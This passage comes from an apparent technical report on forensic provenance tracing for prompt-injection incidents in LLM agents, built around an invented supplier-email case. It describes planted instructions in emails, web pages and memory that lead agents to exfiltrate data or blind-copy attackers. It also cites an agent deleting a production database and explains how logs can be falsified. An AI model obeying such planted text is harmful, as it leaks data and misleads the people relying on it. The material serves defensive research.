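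*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for planted prompts directly. It splits the retrieved text into segments that each make sense as a unit, identifies those that contain planted instructions, then looks for any data the attacker supplied with them. The paper reports accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. Wang, Geng and colleagues object that PromptLocate would miss false facts planted without instructions, and that its design does not suit long contexts.

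In the supplier case, PromptLocate could narrow the search from the whole email to the hidden sentence in E2. But finding a planted instruction doesn't show that the agent followed it. To test that, the investigator could remove only that sentence from E2 and rerun step 5.

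## Following the chain through memory, files, processes and other agents

Suppose E2 also made the agent write a false price in note N. A week later, a colleague asks an agent to update the company's order list from the supplier notes. The agent reads N and runs a shell command, which starts a script that writes orders.csv. That night a scheduled job reads the file and places a large order with the wrong supplier. The order is now the detection point, but the entry point is still E2, in a session that ended a week earlier.

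The log of the ordering session connects the shell command to N, but it shows N only as an internal note. BackTracker could trace past N because its log covers the whole computer and the note is the same object for the process that wrote it and the process that read it. If the harness keeps a separate log for each session, the trace stops at N unless the harness saved N's label with the note and restores it whenever an agent reads the note. An investigator who still has the log of the email session could match a hash of N to the text that call 4 saved, but not after another agent has edited or summarised the note.

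### How a saved note loses its source

*ZoneClaw* (2026) gives an example of a planted rule that passes through memory. A user asks an agent to catch up on six unread emails and update its memory. One email, apparently from the IT department, says the agent must blind-copy an outside address on every email it sends. The agent saves this rule among harmless facts such as a travel booking code. In a new session, it emails a colleague and blind-copies the attacker. It also names the wrong file as the source of the rule, so its explanation would mislead an investigator who relied on it.

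*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model condenses what an agent has read into short memories. In its example, a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor, and the model stores this as the user's own workflow. The stored version no longer looks like an injection or like web content. In tests based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. The models that wrote the memories had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

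Xu and colleagues propose a rule for memories much like ARM's rule for calls. A stored claim has no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform itself recorded an approval for that particular action. The platform also keeps the list of sources, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "user-confirmed" in an email. No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in the tests, but the tests assume that the platform's labels are correct.

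### Why every later reader becomes suspect

Under whole-context labelling, N has the label {E1, E2, E3, P}. After the ordering agent reads N, everything it does gets all four names, including any notes it saves, so dependency explosion no longer stops at the end of a session. If five sessions read N and each saves a note that five more sessions read, 30 sessions carry E2's label after two rounds, even if E2 changed only one figure.

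*AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways of labelling memory. Giving everything from a session the label of its worst source misses nothing, but a single excerpt from an untrusted web page makes most of that session's memory unusable. Labelling each memory by the passages that support it keeps more memory usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between passages, so a memory may get a cleaner label than it should. AgentKernel accepts this risk and relies on separate limits on what the agent's programs may do.

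An investigator can keep both labels, using the cautious one to decide what to include in the search and the finer one to decide what to test first.

*PerMIT* (2026) keeps untrusted memories away from the planner, much as FIDES keeps untrusted emails in variables. The planner gets only an opaque reference to the memory, so a payload planted in one session does not enter the planner's context in the next. This would remove the path from N to the planner's choice of tool. The false price could still do harm if the order list needs the figures in N.

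### Saving the sources along with the note

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, store links between memories as well as labels. Each memory has a list of parents, which are the items in the model's context when it wrote the memory, and each parent *p* has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a memory *c* gets the worst value among its strong parents:

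*trust(c) = max trust(p), over every parent p of c with w(p, c) > τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer sets.

In one scripted test, an agent saved a summary of an outside vendor's document to memory. In the next session, it recalled only the summary and tried to send an email. A system that checked only signatures accepted the summary, because the signature was genuine and it had no record of the vendor document. MemLineage had kept the link between the summary and the document, so it blocked the email. In a live version with gpt-5.3-codex, the agent sent the email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

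The threshold can break a long chain. If the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, it is about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴) at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link and treats the memory as trusted. It also treats a memory with no recorded parents as trusted. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but this also blocks one of their four harmless workflows. An investigator should keep the weak links, since a false price can survive any number of rewrites.

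### Withdrawing a conclusion when its basis fails

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents Tether, a memory system that records what each stored verdict depends on. Several of the team also wrote the provenance survey. They designed Tether for agents that check objects such as software libraries before publishing them. A library passes only if everything it depends on passes too. An agent may remember that a library passed but fail to connect a later notice about a revoked signing key to that verdict, because the notice names only the key.

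When an agent saves a verdict, Tether also saves the exact versions of the objects behind it. Before a later session reads the verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole memory. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, Tether presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

The main test had 720 publishing requests in simulated work histories. The table shows how often the agent published an object that was failing because of something it depended on, and how many checks the agent made per object overall.

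| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Most of the benefit depends on saving the links at the right time. In a smaller test, the agent sometimes checked an object two verification sessions before users stated what it rested on. In those cases, Tether recorded only 66% of the links, and the agent published 22% of the failing objects. Across the whole smaller test, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects with a complete chain of links and 40 of 81 with a missing link. Weaker models also recorded fewer links and failures. With one of them, the agent published 30% of the failing objects in the main test.

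These failures involved no attacker, and Tether has a model extract the links from conversation. The harness can record N's links without a model because it already has a list of everything in the context when the agent calls save_note, and it can store that list with the note. This gives N too many parents, but it includes every item the agent read.

### What a shell command does out of the harness's sight

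The harness records the shell command, in the session that ordered the script to run, and whatever the script prints. It doesn't record which files the script opens or which other programs it starts. An ordinary kernel log contains that activity but not the model's text.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, collect both from outside the agent. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. One program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's traffic with the model while it is readable. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections, and ignores anything that does not come from the agent or its descendants. AgentSight then uses three kinds of evidence to connect a model's reply to a system event:

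- **Process ancestry:** the agent started the process, either directly or through other processes.
- **Time:** the event happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

Process ancestry is the most reliable of these, but it identifies only the agent, not the particular reply. A shared argument can identify the reply if the text is distinctive, such as a long web address.

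Matching a reply to an action by time alone is a guess. Suppose the model sends one reply at 0 milliseconds and another at 200, and a script opens a file at 300. With a 500-millisecond window, both replies match. If the script waits a second before opening the file, neither reply matches. Zheng and colleagues say the three signals together "definitively" establish causation, which is too strong when the link to a particular reply rests on timing.

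In one AgentSight case study, a coding agent had to build a C project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model correctly identified the attack. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9% (0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%), with only three runs of each. The evaluation consists of case studies without precision or recall figures, so AgentSight's accuracy is unknown.

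### Following a file to an unrelated process

AgentSight is less suited to the last part of the ordering example, because the nightly job is not a descendant of the agent. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, designed their system for this kind of gap. It keeps a mark on each process and file that the agent may have influenced, and updates the marks inside the kernel by four rules:

- A marked process passes its mark to any process it starts.
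- A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. In the main test, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script then started a process that read the file. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an application reports about itself, recorded no link between the two scripts. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs for each combination of its two designs and two kinds of processor. It increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

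The perfect score shows that the method is repeatable, but not how accurate it would be in an investigation. Every run used the same scripted scenario with a known answer, and Cui and colleagues report no rate of false edges. The rules would probably produce many, because they mark everything a long-running process writes after it reads one marked file. Agent-Warden also marks the agent from the start, so files it writes can be marked even if it never read anything from outside. A mark therefore shows only that the agent may have influenced the file.

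The current version does not follow memory-mapped files, pipes or shared memory. It also loses the marks on files when the computer restarts, which could easily happen in the week between the email session and the ordering session.

Neither system can trace the order to E2 alone. The full chain needs several records:

| Link, working backward from the order | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The nightly job placed the order | The ordering service's log |
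| The job read orders.csv | The kernel log |
| The script wrote orders.csv | The kernel log |
| The shell command started the script | Process ancestry |
| Note N influenced the shell command or the values it used | Reruns of the ordering session with a different note |
| Call 4 saved N | The source list stored with N, or a matching hash |
| E2 changed the price in N | Reruns of step 4 without E2 |

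### What kernel logs miss

Kernel logs are also less complete than they appear in this table. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested general tools for ordinary computers. Under heavy loads, the four tools that build provenance graphs lost 90% to 100% of the events in most tests. A fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it only writes out a stream of events and doesn't build the graph.

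Even modest losses matter for a long chain. If a logger loses each event independently with probability *p*, a chain of *k* events survives intact with probability

*(1 − p)ᵏ*

The kernel part of the ordering example needs at least three events: the shell starts the script, the script writes orders.csv and the job reads it. If 10% of events are lost, all three survive 73% of the time, but if 95% are lost, they survive only about once in 8,000 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that events are lost independently, and real losses probably come in bursts.

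A program can also falsify a log by changing a system call's arguments after the logger has read them but before the kernel uses them. The log might then name a harmless file while the program opens a different one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument that points to memory the program controls. Loggers can resist this by attaching to the kernel's later security checks, which run after the kernel has copied the arguments. Houssel and colleagues did not test AgentSight, but it attaches to system calls such as those that open files, so it appears to have the same weakness.

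The security checks do not cover everything either. Earlier work cited in the study found that Linux 4.3 had no suitable check for some uses of pipes, repeated messages over a network connection and parts of shared memory. Linux has since added some of the missing checks.

### Links between agents

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the harness should record one edge for the parent's instructions and another for the sub-agent's answer. The instructions carry the label of the parent's context, and the answer carries the labels of everything the sub-agent read. If an agent that had read E2 asked a sub-agent to compare prices, E2 would therefore count as a possible influence on the comparison, even if the sub-agent never opened the inbox.

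A sub-agent can still make the graph smaller. If it reads 20 web pages and returns one line, the parent's context gains only that line. The line's label lists all 20 pages, but the investigator can examine them separately from the rest of the parent's session.

On a shared message board, each post should be an item with its own identifier, author and parents, and each reading of a post should be an event. Without a record of who read what, an investigator has to assume that every agent read every earlier post it had access to. If ten agents each write 20 posts, nine other agents could have read each of the 200 posts. That gives up to 1,800 edges, although many posts may have had no readers.

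*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a way to recover after an agent has written a bad program under the influence of other agents' messages. If *y* is the rejected program, the set of suspect items starts as

*T₀ = {y} ∪ Resp(y)*

where *Resp(y)* contains the messages that contributed to *y*. If the system can't tell which ones did, it includes every untrusted message the agent could see at the time. It then adds everything that the agents' software recorded as derived from those items.

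This list can miss a paraphrase that nobody recorded. During recovery, the system avoids this problem by building the next context only from approved material. An investigator can't avoid it this way, because an unrecorded paraphrase may already have caused harm elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' survey lists provenance across memory and multiple agents as an open problem.

### Tracing forward from E2

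Once reruns have identified E2 as the cause, the investigator can trace forward to look for other damage. King and Chen warn that forward graphs grow quickly, which is especially true here because any session that reads N can pass on N's contents. The investigator can limit the search by time, by kind of sink and by further reruns.

Nothing that happened before call 1 returned E2 can be part of the damage. A session that read an older version of N can also be ruled out, unless E2 reached it by another route. The search has to continue until someone has removed or corrected N and everything derived from it. Suspicion shouldn't fade with age as it does in MORSE, because the price in N is still wrong a week later.

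The investigator can then look for sessions that used a harmful kind of sink, such as sending data outside the company, spending money or changing a record that other people use. Saving a note may not be on that list, but the search still has to follow saved notes. Otherwise, it would stop at N and never reach the order.

Reruns can narrow what is left. The investigator reruns step 4 without E2 to produce a clean version of N, then reruns each later session with the clean note in place of the original. The counts below are invented:

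| Sessions in the following week | Number |
|---|---|
| Had access to the notes folder | 60 |
| Read this version of N or something derived from it | 18 |
| Also used a harmful kind of sink | 7 |
| Acted differently in reruns with a clean note | 2 |

The five sessions that passed the reruns could still be harmful. If a session takes the same action in all 20 reruns with a clean note, it could still act differently in as many as 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for an internal email but not for a large payment. The investigator also has to test any notes those sessions saved, because a false price can end up in a new note without changing the session's other actions.

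Meanwhile, the company can treat every note derived from N as unsettled, as Tether does with verdicts, and restore each one after checking it. If the links are incomplete, withdrawing every note saved since E2 arrived is safer but requires more checking. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agent memory have a version history and a way to roll back changes, which would make withdrawing and restoring notes easier. The company should keep the original N because the investigator needs it for the reruns.

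The logs cannot record what happened to the price list after call 5 sent it outside the company. The investigator can find out which version was sent and whose prices were in it, so that the company can warn those suppliers.

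## Checking a reconstruction and stating how sure it is

Suppose the investigator concludes that E2 caused call 5 and passes the log and graph to a reviewer, perhaps a lawyer for one of the suppliers whose prices leaked. The graph looks convincing because it has a clear start, a clear end and arrows in between, all of which a wrong graph could also have.

### Four ways a trace can be wrong

| Error | What the reviewer sees | Check that exposes it |
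|---|---|---|
| Missing edge | The trace stops at something the company's own agent produced, such as note N, or an argument has a value that nothing in the trace contains | Neutralise every cause in the trace at once and rerun the step; if the call still occurs, something is missing |
| False edge | Two items share some words or a topic | Rerun without the earlier item, both alone and together with the other suspects |
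| Wrong entry point | The trace ends at an item that influenced the call but did not contain the instruction | Remove only the suspected instruction and keep the rest of the item |
| Right entry point, wrong path | Both ends are correct, but something in between is not | Replace each intermediate item separately and leave the entry point in place |

If the call still occurs, the check for a missing edge proves that the trace is incomplete. If the call stops, the trace could still lack an influence that works only in combination with E2.

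False edges often come from text that the model could have produced without the source. Cai and colleagues found that some of NeuroTaint's false alarms involved facts the model could have already known. In the supplier case, the outside address is distinctive enough to be good evidence, but a phrase like "price list" is not. A program can catch some other errors without any reruns, for example by counting steps that use an item before it existed or after it was invalidated, though a graph with no such steps can still be wrong.

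A full rerun might lead an investigator to name the wrong entry point. Suppose page P contained the instruction and the agent found P through the link in E1. A rerun without E1 never reaches P and never sends the price list, so E1 looks responsible. A rerun that keeps E1 but removes the instruction from P would expose the mistake. Reruns can't show whether the sender of E1 also controlled P.

There may also be no attacker. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined public reports of harm by agents and found that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, which the report attributed to development work and the live site sharing the same database. They also found a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's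 investigation had found human error. An investigator who assumes that some email must contain an attack may overlook the actual cause, such as an outdated entry in the company's address book.

A wrong path is easy to miss because the trace still leads to the right email. The agent might have copied the attacker's address from E2 into note N at step 4, then taken it from N at step 5. If the trace has only a direct edge from E2 to call 5, the company may delete E2 and leave the address in N. The investigator can test which source the agent used at step 5 by replacing E2 in that step's input while leaving N unchanged, then replacing N while leaving E2 unchanged.

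### Measuring a tracing method

The reviewer will also want to know how the method performs on sessions with a known history. The usual measures compare the edges it reports with the true ones:

*precision = correct edges reported / all edges reported*

*recall = correct edges reported / all true edges*

These are not enough for an investigation. Suppose a tester arranges a version of the supplier session in which only E2 and F influenced call 5. Three imaginary methods each report which of the seven items in the context influenced the call:

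| Items reported | Precision | Recall | Includes the entry point? | Items to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.29 | 1.00 | Yes | 7 |
| E2 only | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes | 1 |
| F only | 1.00 | 0.50 | No | 1 |

The last two methods have the same precision and recall, but only one of them finds the attacker's email. The first method also finds it, but the investigator still has to read everything, which could be hundreds of items in a long session.

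A single score for all edges can also mislead. The log of the five calls supports 23 edges from model steps to the items they used. If a method copied all 23 correctly but got one inferred edge wrong, its accuracy would be 96% (23/24), even if the wrong edge was the one from E2 to call 5. In their provenance survey, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring logged and inferred edges separately.

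Inferred edges raise the further problem that careful people may draw different graphs of the same session. They may disagree, for example, about whether an observation triggered a step that the agent had already planned. The survey describes three possible responses:

- **Accept several graphs:** annotators define every graph that fits the log, and a method is correct if it produces any of them.
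- **Score each edge:** edges that more annotators marked count for more.
- **Use a minimal graph:** the reference contains only edges that reruns show to be necessary.

The survey leaves the choice open. Scoring each edge seems best for investigations, because a minimal graph can leave out a duplicate cause. If E2 and P each contained a sufficient instruction, the minimal graph could omit one, and the company might clean up only the other. Whichever approach they choose, testers should report how well the annotators agreed, because low agreement makes any score less meaningful.

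False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint had a false-alarm rate of 8% and recall of 93.5%. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a week and ten contain a real flow. At those rates, it would get about nine correct alarms and 800 false ones. Ordinary sessions may cause fewer false alarms than TaintBench's deliberately difficult ones, but precision on a benchmark that is half attacks is still a poor estimate of precision in daily use.

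A second model can remove some false alarms. Cai and colleagues had models decide which of the 203 flows flagged by NeuroTaint were unsafe. Judging by the reported rates, Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows, while GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61 real flows. The model judge in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) did worse, rejecting nearly all the harmless sessions that contained suspicious-looking text.

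They recommend separate false-alarm rates for ordinary sessions, harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. Resisted attacks are especially relevant to tracing. If E3 had also contained a planted instruction that the agent ignored, a method that only searched for planted text might wrongly identify E3 as the entry point.

### A trial on staged sessions

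A tester can measure all this by staging attacks. The trial could work as follows:

1. Plant an instruction in one item of an ordinary session. Prepare a control session that is identical except for the instruction.
2. Run a scripted agent that obeys every instruction it reads. It should cause the harm in the staged session and never in the control.
3. Run the real agent at least 20 times in each session and save the full record.
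4. Keep the harmful runs as cases with a known entry point. Put the runs in which the agent ignored the instruction in a separate group.
5. Add ordinary sessions, harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and accidents with no attacker.
6. Give the tracing method only the log and the detection point, then score its result.

The control and the scripted agent come from the design of Wang, Alam and colleagues, who treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline and makes a second version that lacks only the blamed cause, or hazard *H*. The effect on the probability of harm *h* is

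*τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]*

where *do* means that the experimenter sets the condition. In the database case, current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one.

Across the replications, agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of the controls. If a staged trial had similar rates, at most about one harmful run in 18 would have happened without the planted instruction. This labeling error is small, but the tester should report it.

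ROGUE-AI works from public reports, without the companies' logs, and fills in missing details with neutral defaults. It can therefore show that the blamed cause produces this kind of harm in the tested models, but not that it did so in the original incident. An investigator who has the saved input to step 5 can reconstruct the original incident more closely.

Staging establishes the entry point but not every edge on the path. To find the others, the tester would have to rerun the session for each candidate edge. A 50-call session has 1,225 possible edges between calls, so 20 reruns for each would total 24,500. It therefore makes sense to score complete paths only in short sessions and use long sessions for the other measures. The staged cases should include duplicate instructions, notes that pass between sessions, and calls without arguments such as clear_inbox, since these are known to cause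 trouble.

### What existing benchmarks label

Ready-made tests would save much of this work, but the best-known ones don't score the path from source to sink. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test planted instructions, mainly score whether attacks succeed. ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools, scores unsafe actions.

In the tests by Cai and colleagues, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu but far apart on TaintBench. An investigator choosing between the two methods would have missed that gap by testing only on InjecAgent and ToolEmu.

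*AgentDrift* comes closer to what an investigator needs. It contains 12,536 synthetic sessions, and each of their 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. A method can score points for finding the step where the injection entered and for identifying the hijacked steps. The second score is the overlap between the predicted set *Ŝ* and the true set *S*:

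*overlap = |Ŝ ∩ S| / |Ŝ ∪ S|*

For the supplier session, a method that marked calls 4 and 5 as hijacked would score ½, because only call 5 was.

A simple classifier using surface features found 88% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 23% of those in which the agent continued the user's task and later took one harmful step. The supplier session is more like the second kind.

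The labels apply to steps, so they would not distinguish E1, E2 and E3, which all arrived with call 1. They also provide little evidence about causation, because a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote each session as a complete story, including the tool results and the agent's response to them. No agent read the planted text and then chose what to do, so there is no original run to repeat. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that some hijacked steps are only loosely connected to the instruction. The injection also nearly always arrives at step 2 or 3, so a method could learn to guess the step.

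Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention another benchmark, from Huawei, that labels a main cause and the attack and execution chains in 1,351 sessions derived from AgentDojo and related sources. It sounds better suited to the supplier case, but Huawei had not released the data when they checked on September 6, 2026.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues looked for a benchmark that covers the complete provenance chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to final answers, external effects and recovery. None of the 25 entries in their catalogue covers the whole chain.

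The survey reached this result by grouping the benchmarks into six families and rating each family on seven capabilities. For five capabilities, such as tool calls and memory, a benchmark got the top rating if its release included a label for each case and a score based on those labels. The family then got the rating of its best member. For provenance relations, the top rating required labels for at least three of the survey's nine relations, and for recovery it required a score for repairs. No family got the top rating for either capability.

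Lowering the threshold from three relations to two would change nothing, because the benchmarks that label any relation label only one. Using each family's best member favours the benchmarks, so the method is unlikely to have exaggerated the gap.

The survey's coverage is a greater limitation. Wang and colleagues found their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they warn that a benchmark may exist even if it is not in the catalogue. They assigned the ratings together, without an independent second coder, and rated only whether a capability was present, not how good it was. New releases can also change the ratings. *AgentDrift* is not in the catalogue, but adding it would not overturn the finding, since its sessions involve no memory and it does not score repairs.

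The reviewer of call 5 also doesn't need the complete chain. A benchmark of real agent runs with labels for the planted item, the path and the harmful call would be enough, even if it left out recovery.

### How strongly to state the finding

The wording of a finding should match the tests behind it. The table lists four levels of finding for call 5, from weakest to strongest, using the invented rerun counts from earlier.

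| Level | Finding for call 5 | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The item could have reached the call | E2 was in the model's input when it requested call 5. | The saved input shows that the harness had removed E2, and nothing derived from E2 remained |
| Its content appears in the call | Call 5 sent the price list to an address that appears in E2. | The same address appears in the user's request or page P |
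| Removing it changes the call | The model did not request call 5 when the investigator replaced E2 with a harmless email and reran the step. | The model also fails to request the call in some reruns with E2 unchanged |
| The change holds over repeated runs, and no other item explains it | The model requested call 5 in 17 of 20 runs with E2 and in 1 of 20 without it, and tests of the other items found no other explanation. | The call also stops when the investigator removes P, or the reruns used a different model version |

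In the terminology of Wang and colleagues' survey, the first level is a Use edge, the second may support a Derive edge, and the last two concern Trigger and Depend-on edges. A finding can skip the second level, as it would if E2 had contained an instruction for the agent to run clear_inbox.

A single rerun is weak evidence because a model's behavior varies between runs. If the model requests call 5 in 85% of runs with E2, it doesn't in the other 15%. An investigator who removes E2 and reruns once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the removal.

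For repeated runs, Wang, Alam and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the removed item had no effect. For harm in 17 of 20 runs against 1 of 20, that probability is about one in five million. With only five runs of each kind, it is about 8% for three against none, which does not meet the usual 5% threshold. They call a result "supported" if it meets the threshold, "suggestive" if harm occurred but the result did not meet it, and "not reproduced" if no harm occurred with the blamed cause present.

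A result of "not reproduced" does not rule out the suspected cause. If none of 15 runs shows harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. After 30 such runs, it could still be as high as about 11%. Testing many items also risks blaming harmless ones. If an investigator tests 20 harmless items at the 5% threshold, on average one will appear to matter. Wang, Alam and colleagues adjust their thresholds for the number of tests, and an investigator should do the same.

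To rule out other explanations, the investigator can rerun step 5 with E2 as the only outside item, then with all the outside items except E2. If the call occurs only in the first rerun, E2 is enough to produce it and the other items together are not. The investigator should also state in the finding whether the company could have edited the log, because all four levels depend on the log.

If these tests show that the call needed both E2 and P, the investigator should change the finding to "E2 and P together caused call 5" and look into who controlled the page.
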